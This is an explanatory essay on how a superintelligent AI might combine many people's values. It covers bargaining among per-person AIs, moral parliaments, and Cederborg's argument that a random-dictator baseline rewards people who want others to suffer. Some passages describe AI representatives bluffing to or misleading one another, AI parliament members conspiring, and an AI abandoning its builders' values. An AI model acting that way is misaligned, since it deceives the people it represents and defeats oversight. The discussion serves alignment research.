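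A bargaining solution always gives an answer, which can also be a drawback. Unlike CEV, it treats a utility of 6.2 the same way whether the extrapolation behind it was firm or barely better than a guess. The designers could add a rule that leaves a question undecided when the utilities are too uncertain, but they would have to take it from CEV or invent one.

### One AI for each person

In January 2010, Wei Dai also proposed his own bargaining scheme on LessWrong. He wanted AI to represent a group without averaging utilities that nobody can compare. His scheme would build one AI for each person, with that person's utility function. At a time set in advance, a random draw would pick one AI to take over the universe. Until then, the AIs would negotiate, with help enforcing their agreements if necessary.

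If the AIs agree on nothing, the draw decides who rules, and every possible ruler is equally likely. This random-dictator baseline is the disagreement point, and the AIs look for plans that everybody prefers to it. Dai presumed that they would all commit to one such plan, so it would no longer matter which of them won the draw. One advantage he listed is that designers could build on the negotiating ability AIs will need anyway. The other is that the scheme looks fair because everyone starts with the same chance. He later found that Yudkowsky had already mentioned a very similar idea.

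In the original 10-unit example, the scheme leaves Ana and Ben with nothing to negotiate about. Each has a 50% chance of all 10 units, which is worth 5, and no division gives both more than 5. If both dislike gambles as Ben does in the table, each values the draw at only 2.5 certain units, so an equal split is much better for both. They could also gain from negotiating if they wanted different things, because each could give up what the other valued more.

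Some readers objected that powerful people would never accept equal bargaining power after working hard for their position. Dai replied that the scheme could use other weights, because his main idea was to combine preferences through supervised bargaining. Others pointed out that "equal bargaining power" is vague, since a person's values may make them easier to threaten. Dai suggested treating any outcome worse than the draw as equal to it, so that threatening a terrible outcome would gain nothing.

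Another reader thought that merging people's preferences directly would be fairer than having AIs negotiate, and would allow better results. Dai agreed that negotiation was probably not the best method, but thought it better than earlier proposals. He also thought the direct approach was circular, because working out what human preference is requires knowing how to combine different people's preferences, and the right way to combine them may depend on what human preference is.

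The scheme has many principals and many AIs, but it does not describe a multipolar world. When a reader suggested keeping the AIs in a virtual space with no physical powers, Dai said he had already meant something like this, with a supervising process that governs the talks and then releases one AI. Somebody must therefore control all the AIs before the talks begin, and one AI controls everything afterward. Governments and companies that already run their own AIs would have to agree to use the same baseline, and the strongest of them would have little reason to let a random draw decide who rules.

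### What people gain by exaggerating

Dai accepted a further objection as a real problem. A person who wants 6 units of something could build an AI that wants 12 and have it "concede" 6 in return for favours elsewhere. He said this was a standard concern in bargaining theory, and that AIs would need a solution to it before they could negotiate with each other.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10 units of land and 10 units of water. Ana values land at 1 per unit and has no use for water. Ben values both at 1 per unit. If both are honest and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution gives Ana all the land and Ben all the water, and each share is worth 10 to the person who receives it.

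Suppose Ben claims to value water at only 0.1 a unit. He still gets all the water, because Ana doesn't want any. But his reported gain from it is now 1 instead of 10, so the rule gives him some of the land as well. If Ana gets *x* units of land, the product is *x*(11 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5.5, so Ben gets the other 4.5 units.

| | Ana receives | Ben receives | True value to Ana, Ben |
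|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 10 land | 10 water | 10, 10 |
| Ben understates water | 5.5 land | 4.5 land, 10 water | 5.5, 14.5 |
| Ana also claims to value water at 1 | 10 water | 10 land | 0, 10 |

In the last row, Ana tries to defend herself by pretending to want the water. The rule treats both reports as true and gives her all the water and Ben all the land. She would have done better to stay honest. Ben gets no more than if both had been honest, so half the value they could have shared is lost.

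An even simpler way to gain is to hide caution. If Ben dislikes gambles but reports that he doesn't, his share under the Nash solution rises from 3.3 units to 5.

### Would reading the mind directly prevent it?

The reader who raised the problem allowed one exception, for a designer who could extract a sincere and accurate utility function from each person's brain. Extrapolating volitions would involve something like that extraction. An AI that worked from Ben's mind would find that he wants the water, regardless of what he said.

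But another reader pointed out that people can alter their own preferences strategically, and that someone might not care if this made his future self unhappy. Before the bargain, Ben could train himself to care little for water and crave land. He would then end up with 4.5 units of land and 10 of water. He would no longer enjoy the water, but his earlier self might have wanted this outcome for him.

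CEV's conditions would undo some of this. If the modelled Ben learns that he took up his craving for land to win a negotiation, he may reject it, just as the modelled Fred rejected his hatred of Steve. Ben could try to prevent this by also teaching himself to approve of the craving. An AI could instead rely on evidence of what people wanted before anyone announced the bargain. This would make strategic changes much harder, but it would ignore sincere changes of heart since then, and no such evidence would exist for children born later.

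It also matters which AI does the extrapolating. A single AI that extrapolates everyone by the same method doesn't need anyone to report what they want. If Ben's own AI extrapolates him, Ana's AI learns about his volition only from what Ben's AI tells it. Ben no longer has any reason to mislead his own AI, so being a good liar gives him no advantage. But his AI now has the reason to mislead Ana's AI that Ben himself would have had, and it would probably be better at it.

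Two such representatives can miss an agreement that both principals want. Suppose they are dividing 10 units. Ana's representative says that anything under 7 is worse for her than no agreement, and Ben's says the same about anything under 6. Both claims are false, but the demands add up to 13, so Ana and Ben get nothing. Each representative has to weigh the larger share it might win by bluffing against the chance that negotiations break down. They will risk more bluffing when a breakdown would do less harm.

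Extrapolation prevents the parties from exaggerating their preferences only if they all trust the same reading of the minds involved. Separate AIs could establish that trust by letting a common inspector examine each principal, or by checking one another's methods.

### What utilities leave out

Everything so far assumes that an extrapolated volition can be expressed as a utility function, but it may not be complete enough for that. Suppose Ana's volition settles that more units are better, but not how cautious she should be about losing them. Her utility could be the number of units or its square root, and thoughtful versions of her disagree about which. If Ben is risk-neutral, the Nash solution gives her anything from 3.3 to 5 units, depending on how cautious she is assumed to be. CEV would treat the disagreement as a reason for the AI to hold back. A bargain requires someone to choose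 one utility function for Ana, and her own representative will choose the number of units because that gets her 5.

Duties cause more trouble. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions is that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose Otto believes he must never let anyone destroy a certain shrine, and would not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk to it for any amount of land. His preferences break this condition, so no finite number can represent what the shrine is worth to him.

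An AI could approximate Otto's duty with a very large number, but the Nash solution can then give him fewer units. Suppose Otto and Ben are dividing 10 units. Otto values the shrine at 1,000 and each unit he gets at 1, while Ben values only his own units. If the shrine is safe whether or not they agree, they get 5 units each. If it will be destroyed unless they agree, Otto gains at least 1,000 from any agreement that saves it. When Otto gets *y* units, the product of their gains is (1,000 + *y*)(10 − *y*), which is largest when *y* is 0, so Ben gets all 10 units and Otto gets only the shrine. This happens whenever Otto values the shrine at 10 or more, so taking his duty more seriously does not help him.

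The parties could instead rule out every outcome that violates anyone's duty. This respects Otto's duty, but it also gives people a reason to describe what they want as a duty. If Ben persuaded the others that he had a sacred obligation to hold at least 8 of the 10 units, the Nash solution would give him exactly 8. A rule that accepted only widely recognised duties would prevent this, but it would also exclude the convictions of small sects and of anyone who had reached new convictions through reflection.

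Some duties concern what a person does, not only what happens. Otto might refuse to break one promise even to prevent five others from breaking theirs. His utilities can reflect this if each outcome records who did what. A refusal to trade is harder to accommodate. Otto may think that accepting land in return for the shrine, or even discussing a price, would be a betrayal. A bargaining solution uses only the utilities that an agreement produces, so if the AI leaves the way an agreement is reached out of Otto's utilities, the rule will put him into deals he considers shameful. If the AI includes it, every deal may be worse for him than no deal. The rule can then return only the disagreement point, which leaves Ben without an agreement too, although he had no objection to trading.

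## How does a moral parliament work, and can its delegates stand for people?

A bargaining solution needs a utility for every outcome, which is hard to supply for convictions like Otto's. A *moral parliament* requires less. Each moral view gets some delegates, who bargain and vote, and they can concentrate their votes on whatever matters most according to that view. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the model for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, so the delegates originally represented theories.

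Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, describes someone who is unsure whether to care about total or average happiness. An action would raise the total by 5 units but lower the average by 2, perhaps by creating a person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else. The most popular approach among philosophers is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. This means scoring each option by how strongly each theory favours it, weighting the scores by how probable the theories are, and choosing the option with the highest sum. But that requires an exchange rate between units of total and average happiness, and neither theory supplies one.

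### How the delegates decide

Bostrom's parliament works in five steps:

1. The person gives each theory a *credence*, which is how probable she thinks it is.
2. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, a theory she thinks 20% likely gets 20.
3. The delegates bargain, offering support on one issue in return for support on another.
4. They vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
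5. The person does whatever got the most votes.

The delegates are wrong to believe that a lottery decides the outcome, but the belief gives them a reason to bargain for every vote. If they knew that the most votes always won, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to a utilitarian theory on which only total happiness matters. She would live selfishly, except that she might give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the few utilitarian delegates would give up their influence elsewhere to get this. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and left much of it unspecified.

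### A minority buys the issue it cares about

Suppose Mara has to decide whether to leave her savings to a clinic or an animal shelter, and whether to take a job running a battery-egg farm. She is torn between a theory on which only human welfare counts, common-sense morality with its special duties to her children, and a theory on which animals count as much as people. Each theory gets 10 points, split between the two issues according to how much each matters on that theory. The points don't measure how one theory's stakes compare with another's.

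| | Human welfare | Common sense | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Savings | clinic, 9 | clinic, 7 | shelter, 1 |
| Job | take it, 1 | take it, 3 | refuse it, 9 |

The delegates expect that if they all vote for what they prefer, there is an 80% chance that the clinic gets the money and an 80% chance that Mara takes the job. The animal-welfare delegates offer to vote for the clinic if the human-welfare delegates vote against the job. With this trade, the clinic is certain to get the money, and the chance that Mara refuses the job rises from 20% to 70%.

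| Points | Human welfare | Common sense | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without a trade | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Expected with the trade | 9.3 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Actual result of the trade | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| If delegates knew that most votes win | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the supposed lottery, the minority can trade away its 20% chance of sending the money to the shelter. In the last row, the minority has no such chance, so the other delegates have no reason to bargain with it.

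A minority that opposes everyone else on every issue can sometimes trade all its other votes for unanimous support on one. This works only if each of the others puts a smaller share of its points on that issue than the minority's share of the delegates. The human-welfare theory puts 10% of its points on the job, which is less than the minority's 20% of the delegates, so its delegates would accept. The common-sense theory puts 30% on it, so its delegates would not.

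The trade could also go badly for the minority. Suppose the human-welfare delegates bargain harder and only 25 of them vote against the job. The animal-welfare delegates would still accept, because they expect 45% of the vote to give them a 45% chance of winning, worth about 4 points. But the option with the most votes wins, so Mara takes the job by 55 votes to 45, and the animal-welfare delegates get nothing.

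### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop Bostrom's sketch and name its voting rule *proportional chances voting*. Before each vote, delegates can trade votes, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This resembles picking a dictator at random, but Newberry and Ord note that the winning ballot may be for a compromise its owner agreed to in bargaining. Like Bostrom, they would let the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, but would then choose the option with the most votes.

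Their main example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10% to one that counts all animals including clams, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, even though she thinks ordering it is 60% likely to be wrong. If she picks the option with the best chance of being permissible, she orders the linguine, which she thinks is 50% likely to be permissible.

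Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates want it most, but none would strongly object to it, while some would strongly object to each of the other two dishes. The example doesn't include the strength of each preference, so this is a judgment about how the bargaining would go.

The parliament also resists *fanaticism*, where a very improbable theory determines what someone does because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. For example, someone who maximised expected choiceworthiness might arrange her whole life around a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, even though she thought it almost certainly false. In a parliament, that theory would have hardly any delegates, however high its stakes.

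The delegates can also find good compromises. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. The rescuer is torn equally between Peter Singer's view that the animals count equally and Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. She can save all the giraffes or all the canaries by blocking one shaft. If she blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive, and if she divides her bricks between the shafts, every animal dies.

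Saving the giraffes is worth 10 on both views, while saving the canaries is worth 20 on Singer's and 5 on Kagan's. A coin toss between the two is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9 if we add up the survivors, although Kaczmarek and colleagues list it as 16 and 8. Either way, blocking neither is worth more than the coin toss on both views, so both sides' delegates would vote for it.

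Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament could also choose compromises that nobody maximising expected choiceworthiness would pick. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both. Whatever the exchange rate between the theories, one of the extreme options has a higher expected score than the compromise. But under proportional chances voting, two equal groups of delegates would each expect a score of 5.5 if they voted for their favourites, so they would also reject the compromise unless they disliked gambles.

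### When Nash bargaining replaces the vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with the Nash solution, applied directly to the theories, and use the credence in each theory as its bargaining weight. As when the bargainers are people, this needs no exchange rate between theories. The result is also the same whether someone lists one theory at 20% or two identical versions of it at 10% each.

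The result depends on how people divide up their decisions. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is split equally between utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more than the killing, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more than the donation. Each cell gives the utilitarian score first.

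| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the two decisions separately, the theories disagree about each one and neither has anything to trade. Under the Nash solution, she tosses a coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. If she takes the decisions together, she reduces extinction risk and lets the two die, which scores 9 under both theories.

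Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem, as long as the theories treat the two decisions as independent of each other. Newberry and Ord admit that in their parliament, separate votes can produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. A single vote on everything a person will ever do would fix this, but nobody could carry it out. Negotiations between AI representatives would have the same weakness, and whoever set the agenda could stop a minority from trading by sending the issues it cares about to separate negotiations.

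With only two options, the Nash solution also ignores how much is at stake on each theory. *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides by Greaves, gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably lead them to abstain, but the Nash solution has them eat meat with 90% probability.

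The Nash solution supports the common habit of splitting a donation between charities when the donor is unsure which moral theory to follow. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that it supports equally well a weighted coin toss that gives all the money to one charity. They doubt that people who split their donations would accept the coin toss, so the rule does not capture what attracts people to splitting.

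They also find that Nash bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but not immune to it. An improbable theory can still determine the outcome if failing to agree would be far worse according to the probable theory than according to the improbable one. They tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that puts the theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores, though they think fanaticism is the best reason to disagree.

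Greaves's slides describe another problem, which arises with theories but not with people. Suppose someone gives a little credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. The gain under that theory is zero for every option, so the Nash product is always zero and the rule cannot choose. People bargaining with each other could leave out anyone who didn't care. Greaves thinks this points to a real difference between bargaining and moral uncertainty.

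### The voting rule changes the answer

Newberry and Ord show that many rival approaches can also be described as parliaments. Following the most probable theory is like giving the largest party complete power. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is like a vote in which delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins.

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users compare several such rules. Rethink Priorities, a research group that helps donors choose between causes, built it for dividing a budget among charitable projects. Users choose how many delegates to give each *worldview*, a package of moral commitments and attitudes to risk. The tool represents each worldview with scores from 0 to 1 for things like how much animals, future people and justice matter. It combines these scores with assumptions about 19 invented projects to calculate how strongly each worldview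 favours each project.

Rethink Priorities built a parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so about two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament had nine projects to choose from, covering global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. The same delegates produced very different budgets under different rules:

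| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the most probable worldview | Projects to prevent global catastrophes |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes |
| Nash bargaining | One of the widest spreads |

Factual assumptions also affected the results. In another parliament, which represented all worldviews equally, a fund to warn the public about existential threats did badly at first. Raising the assumed scale of its effects tenfold made it a favourite under Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness, but not under approval voting.

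These results show how sensitive the model is, but they don't identify the right rule. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that its scores might not fit people who think in terms of duties, and that such people might behave differently in a parliament. A single donor can try several rules and consider why their results differ. But if Ana and Otto had to choose a rule together, each could run the tool first and insist on whichever rule favoured them.

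### Replacing theories with people

Rethink Priorities also suggests that the number of delegates can reflect how much weight different stakeholders should get, so delegates can represent people. Ana, Ben, Mara and Otto could each have 25 delegates, who would follow that person's extrapolated volition. If Mara were still unsure about ethics after extrapolation, she could divide her 25 among the theories she found plausible.

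Delegates who stand for people can benefit from trading, just as delegates who stand for moral theories can. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the donations cancel out. Both theories favour malaria nets over wasting the money, so she should buy nets. If Ana held one view, Ben held the other, and each had an AI that acted alone, the AIs would waste the money in the same way. Ana's and Ben's delegates could agree to buy nets instead.

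Strong preferences still count for more, so minorities can win on the issues they care about most. Arbital's example is a small group that strongly objects to hurting animals. In a parliament, 5% of the delegates could win a ban by putting all their points on it, if everyone else put less than 5% of their points on being free to hurt animals. Under CEV the objection counts by itself, but in a parliament the minority has to give up votes on other issues to get the ban. If its members disagree with everyone else only about animals, they have nothing to trade. They would do better to pretend to disagree about other things, or to threaten to vote for things they don't want.

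Several other parts of the model depend on the delegates standing for theories:

- *Shares.* Mara's credences add up to 100% because they are probabilities, and evidence can change them. Ana's share of a parliament is not the probability that she is right, and she shouldn't lose delegates because others find her values implausible. Equal shares need an argument from fairness, and larger shares for powerful people need some other argument, such as keeping them from leaving.
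- *Harm.* In Mara's parliament, the human-welfare and animal-welfare delegates made a deal that left the common-sense theory slightly worse off. This wronged nobody, since a theory has no life that can go badly. If those delegates had stood for Ben, and the job had been his, two other people would have traded away his living without asking him.
- *Motions.* When one person is deciding, she picks the questions. If people can propose motions, Ana and Ben could propose taking Otto's land just so that he would pay them to drop the idea. The parliament would let him buy protection, but he would be paying to keep what was already his.
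- *Deception.* Newberry and Ord can simply assume that imaginary delegates believe in the lottery, and they concede that real ones would see through it. AI representatives would probably see through it immediately. The principals would then have to hold a real lottery, which might enact something that almost everyone rejects, or announce that the most votes win and give up the protection for minorities.

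The principals could agree on a list of rights that no vote can override, which would protect Ben's livelihood and Otto's land. But they would need the list before they could safely vote, so the parliament could not write it for them.

### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliament whose members are AI systems. They worry that a powerful AI might abandon the values its builders gave it if it accepted an evolutionary debunking argument. If a woman discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, she no longer has good reason to hold that belief, though it could still be true by coincidence. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to morality. If natural selection shaped people's values without tracking any moral truth, perhaps people have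 no good reason to hold them.

Dale and Saad therefore want to give power to a group of AIs that think differently from each other, not to any single AI. Developers could vary the members' designs, training data or instructions, and confine them to a virtual setting where they can affect the world only by voting. The parliament would act only with a high level of agreement. An argument that misleads some members should fail to mislead others, so the parliament's mistakes would mostly be failures to act, which developers could correct by updating the members.

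Dale and Saad's parliament keeps more of CEV than Newberry and Ord's does. It leaves things as they are unless its members agree, much as Yudkowsky's AI would wait for coherence. Newberry and Ord's delegates always reach a decision, and the supposed lottery pushes them to trade. But Dale and Saad's parliament also shares some of CEV's weaknesses. They recognise that doing nothing can be dangerous in combat or in a car on a motorway, and that a large parliament needing unanimity might never act. If each member represented a person, a unanimity rule would also give Otto back his veto.

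Dale and Saad are unsure whether members should talk to each other before voting. Discussion could make decisions easier for human overseers to understand, but it could lead to groupthink or let members conspire. They suggest that members could reason and vote separately instead. That would also rule out vote trading, which protects minorities in the original model.

The paper outlines a test but reports no results from it. Researchers would train three copies of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, to answer as people with different moral outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties, and a follower of common-sense morality. They would show the copies invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't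 exist. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

Suppose each member has a 10% chance of falling for the argument. If their mistakes are independent, all three will vote to kill the person in about one test in a thousand. If they always make the same mistakes, this will happen in about one test in ten. Three copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, even if they were trained to sound different, so the real rate could be much closer to one in ten.

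## What happens if no agreement is reached, and who gains from the answer?

Arbital suggests a parliament like Bostrom's for CEV. When the delegates in such a parliament represent people, they expect a lottery among the ballots, so a delegate with no deal to honour votes for whatever its principal wants most. This amounts to a random-dictator baseline if the delegates can't agree.

Thomas Cederborg studies which AI goals would be dangerous even if the AI pursued them exactly as its builders intended. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about on*, he explains that this baseline gives extra influence to anyone who values other people's suffering for its own sake.

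### Paying people not to create hell

Cederborg assumes that extrapolation works perfectly and that each delegate represents its principal faithfully. In the scenario, a few people sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. If there is no deal, their delegates will vote for that punishment, and everyone expects those votes to have a small chance of winning. The other delegates can remove this chance only by offering the fanatics something they like better.

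The fanatics would trade their small chance of the worst punishment for near certainty of a milder one. The heretics' delegates will accept if suffering the milder punishment for certain is less bad than a small chance of the worst. The milder punishment could still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic to care about and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. His argument requires only that the AI could think of something far worse.

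Some heretics may also vote to punish the others. Suppose half of them would rather convert than risk the lottery. The fanatics can offer to spare these converts if their delegates vote to punish the rest, and the delegates may find this the best deal available.

Wei Dai's safeguard against threats counts any outcome worse than the draw as equal to the draw. It doesn't help here, because the fanatics aren't bluffing and the harm they would do is already part of the draw.

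The flaw was easy to miss while the delegates represented moral theories, because a delegate for average happiness would not want to hurt a delegate for total happiness. But among billions of people, some will want to hurt others. Cederborg says the problem went unnoticed for more than a decade, which he takes as evidence that it is hard to foresee what a proposed goal would lead to.

### How many people would it take?

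Yudkowsky put figures on the problem in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people, if they ruled, would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while any other ruler would create a world worth +1 to everyone else. An outcome with nothing good or bad in it is worth 0. For someone outside the 1%, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

She would therefore rather accept an outcome worth nothing than take part in the lottery. The 1% could demand that all resources be used their way in return for not creating hell.

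If the hostile share is *p* and hell is worth −*h*, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*. This is zero when *p* = 1/(1 + *h*), so if *h* is 100, the break-even share is 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

The calculation assumes that everyone outside the 1% would be happy with any of the others as ruler. If many of them would rule selfishly, the lottery is worth even less, and a smaller hostile group would be enough to produce the same result. A value of −100 means that a person would accept a gamble between heaven and hell, instead of nothing, only if heaven were at least 100 times as likely as hell. The figures don't compare one person's suffering with another's.

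Yudkowsky's figures also show the most that the 1% could demand, and a bargaining rule might give them less. Suppose one person in 100 is hostile, and everyone values resources in proportion to the amount. The other 99 all want the same use of whatever he doesn't take. He thinks that controlling everything without hurting anyone would be half as good as ruling over a hell. Under the Nash solution, he gets the following share:

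| Value of hell to each of the others | His share of all resources |
|---|---|
| −100 | 3% |
| −1,000 | 12% |
| −10,000 | 100% |

He needs 2% to make up for losing his one-in-a-hundred chance of ruling, so with Yudkowsky's figures he gains little from the Nash solution. But his share rises with the harm he would do. In the last row, the lottery is worth about −99 to each of the others, so they would be much better off even with nothing, and might accept some suffering as part of a deal.

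Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's point was more than enough reason not to use a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV, though he thought people of present intelligence probably shouldn't try anyway. CEV's original rule, to act only on coherence, involves no lottery. Under that rule, the victims' strong objection should stop the AI from hurting them, and a hostile minority could not demand concessions in return for sparing them.

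### Would limits, rarity or exclusion solve it?

One reader of Cederborg's argument replied that human preferences are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for someone. If the milder punishment is already close to that limit, the heretics gain almost nothing by agreeing to it, so they will refuse.

This is right about the most extreme deals. With 1% of people hostile and a limit of −100, nobody would accept a deal worth less than −0.01, which rules out Cederborg's tormented minds. But the fanatics could still take nearly everything else. To prevent that, the limit has to be much closer to zero. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best one is good, half the population would have to be hostile before the lottery became worthless.

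Cederborg thinks the worst punishment would always be far worse than the milder one, because the victims can understand the milder one, while a superintelligence could design the worst one using ideas they couldn't understand. But the deal depends on how much worse the victims' extrapolated selves would consider it when choosing between gambles, and nobody knows that. The builders could set a low limit on how much worse it counts, but Ana's delegate might then accept risks that Ana would refuse.

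Another reader doubted that anyone would still want eternal torture after reflection. CEV's conditions seem likely to remove some hatred, as they did when the modelled Fred rejected his wish to kill Steve. But Fred already believed that hatred never justifies killing. Someone who thinks justice demands punishment has no such belief that would lead them to reject it, and Cederborg points out that this outlook is built from common moral instincts. People often think wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that anyone who could punish them but doesn't is also at fault.

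Existing evidence can't settle how many such people would remain. In one survey that a reader cited, more than 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. This is well above the break-even share, but a questionnaire answer is very different from an extrapolated volition. The rarity of hostile people also helps less if hell is worse. Even if only one person in a million is hostile, the lottery becomes worthless when hell is worth −999,999.

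The same reader thought future minds might be capable of joy as intense as their worst suffering, which would make heaven worth more and weaken the threat of hell. But an AI that can design minds for joy could presumably design them for suffering too.

The builders could exclude the fanatics, who have few allies. But the builders would then be deciding whose values count, which CEV was meant to prevent, and people who feared being excluded next would have a reason to fight over the project. Exclusion would also leave in place the rule that rewards hostility. If the builders remove the cruellest 1%, the biggest advantage goes to the cruellest person who remains. In Cederborg's example, someone would agree not to hurt anyone in return for more than his share of distant galaxies, and he gets more galaxies the more harm he wants to do.

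If the builders tried to delete cruel wishes but keep the people who have them, they would need a list of forbidden motives that covered more than the wish to cause suffering. Some people don't care about suffering as such and merely want heretics to undergo a particular treatment. Others think an AI that spares heretics is wicked. The list would also have to cover motives the builders had never imagined.

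Cederborg compares two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff wants people to hold the right views about animals, and he wants them punished if they still eat meat after learning all the facts. The two might be hard to tell apart in a political debate, but in this parliament one Jeff could have more power than a large number of Todds. Arbital had recommended the parliament partly so that people like Todd could get what they want.

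### Other starting points

The lottery is only one possible disagreement point. Suppose Ana and Otto can use an AI to produce a total of 60 units if they agree, and each values only their own units. Otto owns more than Ana today. Ana is ill, and without the AI nobody will find a cure. She also depends on other people more than Otto does, so she would do worse than him if each had half the land and no contact with the other. The Nash solution gives each of them what they would have without a deal, plus half of the remaining units.

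| What happens without a deal | Ana, Otto without a deal | Ana, Otto with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Present holdings continue | 10, 20 | 25, 35 |
| Nobody builds the AI | 2, 20 | 21, 39 |
| Each is left alone with half the land | 8, 16 | 26, 34 |
| Random dictator, neither hostile | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Random dictator, Otto would harm Ana | 10, 30 | 20, 40 |

In the last row, Otto as ruler would take all 60 units and do Ana harm worth −40 to her. He has only a slight wish to hurt her, but he still ends up with 10 more units than he would without it.

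A *status quo* baseline lets people keep what they have now. It protects them from new threats, but it favours those who are already rich or powerful. It also treats existing injustices as entitlements, so a slave would have to bargain for her freedom.

If the baseline is a world with no AI, people who would do well without it have the advantage. The old and the sick have the most to lose if talks fail, so they bargain from a weak position. Somebody also has to predict what would happen without the AI. A government's share could depend heavily on whether the forecast is peace or war, so the government would have a reason to argue for the forecast that gives it more.

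*Leaving each party alone* stops Otto from threatening Ana, because he can't reach her if they fail to agree. It favours people who need little from others. Like separate domains, it doesn't settle how large each party's share should be or who protects the beings that Otto might create.

The parliament could also drop the lottery and announce that the most votes win. Cederborg notes that a united 51% could then do anything it liked to the other 49%, even if it only slightly preferred to hurt them. An all-powerful AI serving the majority would remove the risk of unrest or civil war that such an attempt carries in ordinary politics.

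Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets the winner pick only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would have been with no superintelligence. This would rule out hell, but Cederborg argues that it would also rule out every other outcome. Suppose Otto thinks that an AI which spares heretics is wicked, and would rather have no AI than let a wicked one decide the world's future. Ana is a heretic and doesn't want to be punished. Whether the AI punishes her or spares her, the outcome will be worse for one of them than having no AI.

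The same thing can happen without hatred. Cederborg imagines two worshippers of the ancient Egyptian gods. Builders once pulled down an old temple and used its stones for a newer one, which is now in ruins too. One worshipper thinks that whoever has the power to rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and the other thinks the same about the newer one. If each would rather have no AI than an AI that rebuilds the wrong temple or neither, the winner again has nothing to choose from.

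More resources don't help if one person insists on exactly what another refuses. That is the problem with one reader's reply that an AI able to reach vast numbers of stars should find some arrangement that suits everybody. When economists call a policy good for everyone, they usually ignore the objections of people who would be upset to see heretics prosper. The builders could also ignore some objections, but they would have to decide which ones, and the people they ignored would lose the protection that the rule promised.

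The builders of a single AI can choose a baseline. When governments and companies have their own AIs, however, each party's disagreement point is whatever it could get by itself, including by force. Their representatives may adopt a fairer baseline as a convention, but a powerful party has little reason to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if it refused.

### A say over wishes about oneself

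Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He suggests a rule under which the AI ignores a preference about Steve unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule applies to everyone.

In Yudkowsky's example, the AI would ignore the wish for a hell. If one of the 1% won the lottery, he could use the resources for himself, an outcome worth 0 to everybody else. The lottery would then be worth 0.99 to the others, and they would refuse any deal worth less. Ignoring the wish would remove the hostile group's threat and still give everyone an equal chance in the draw.

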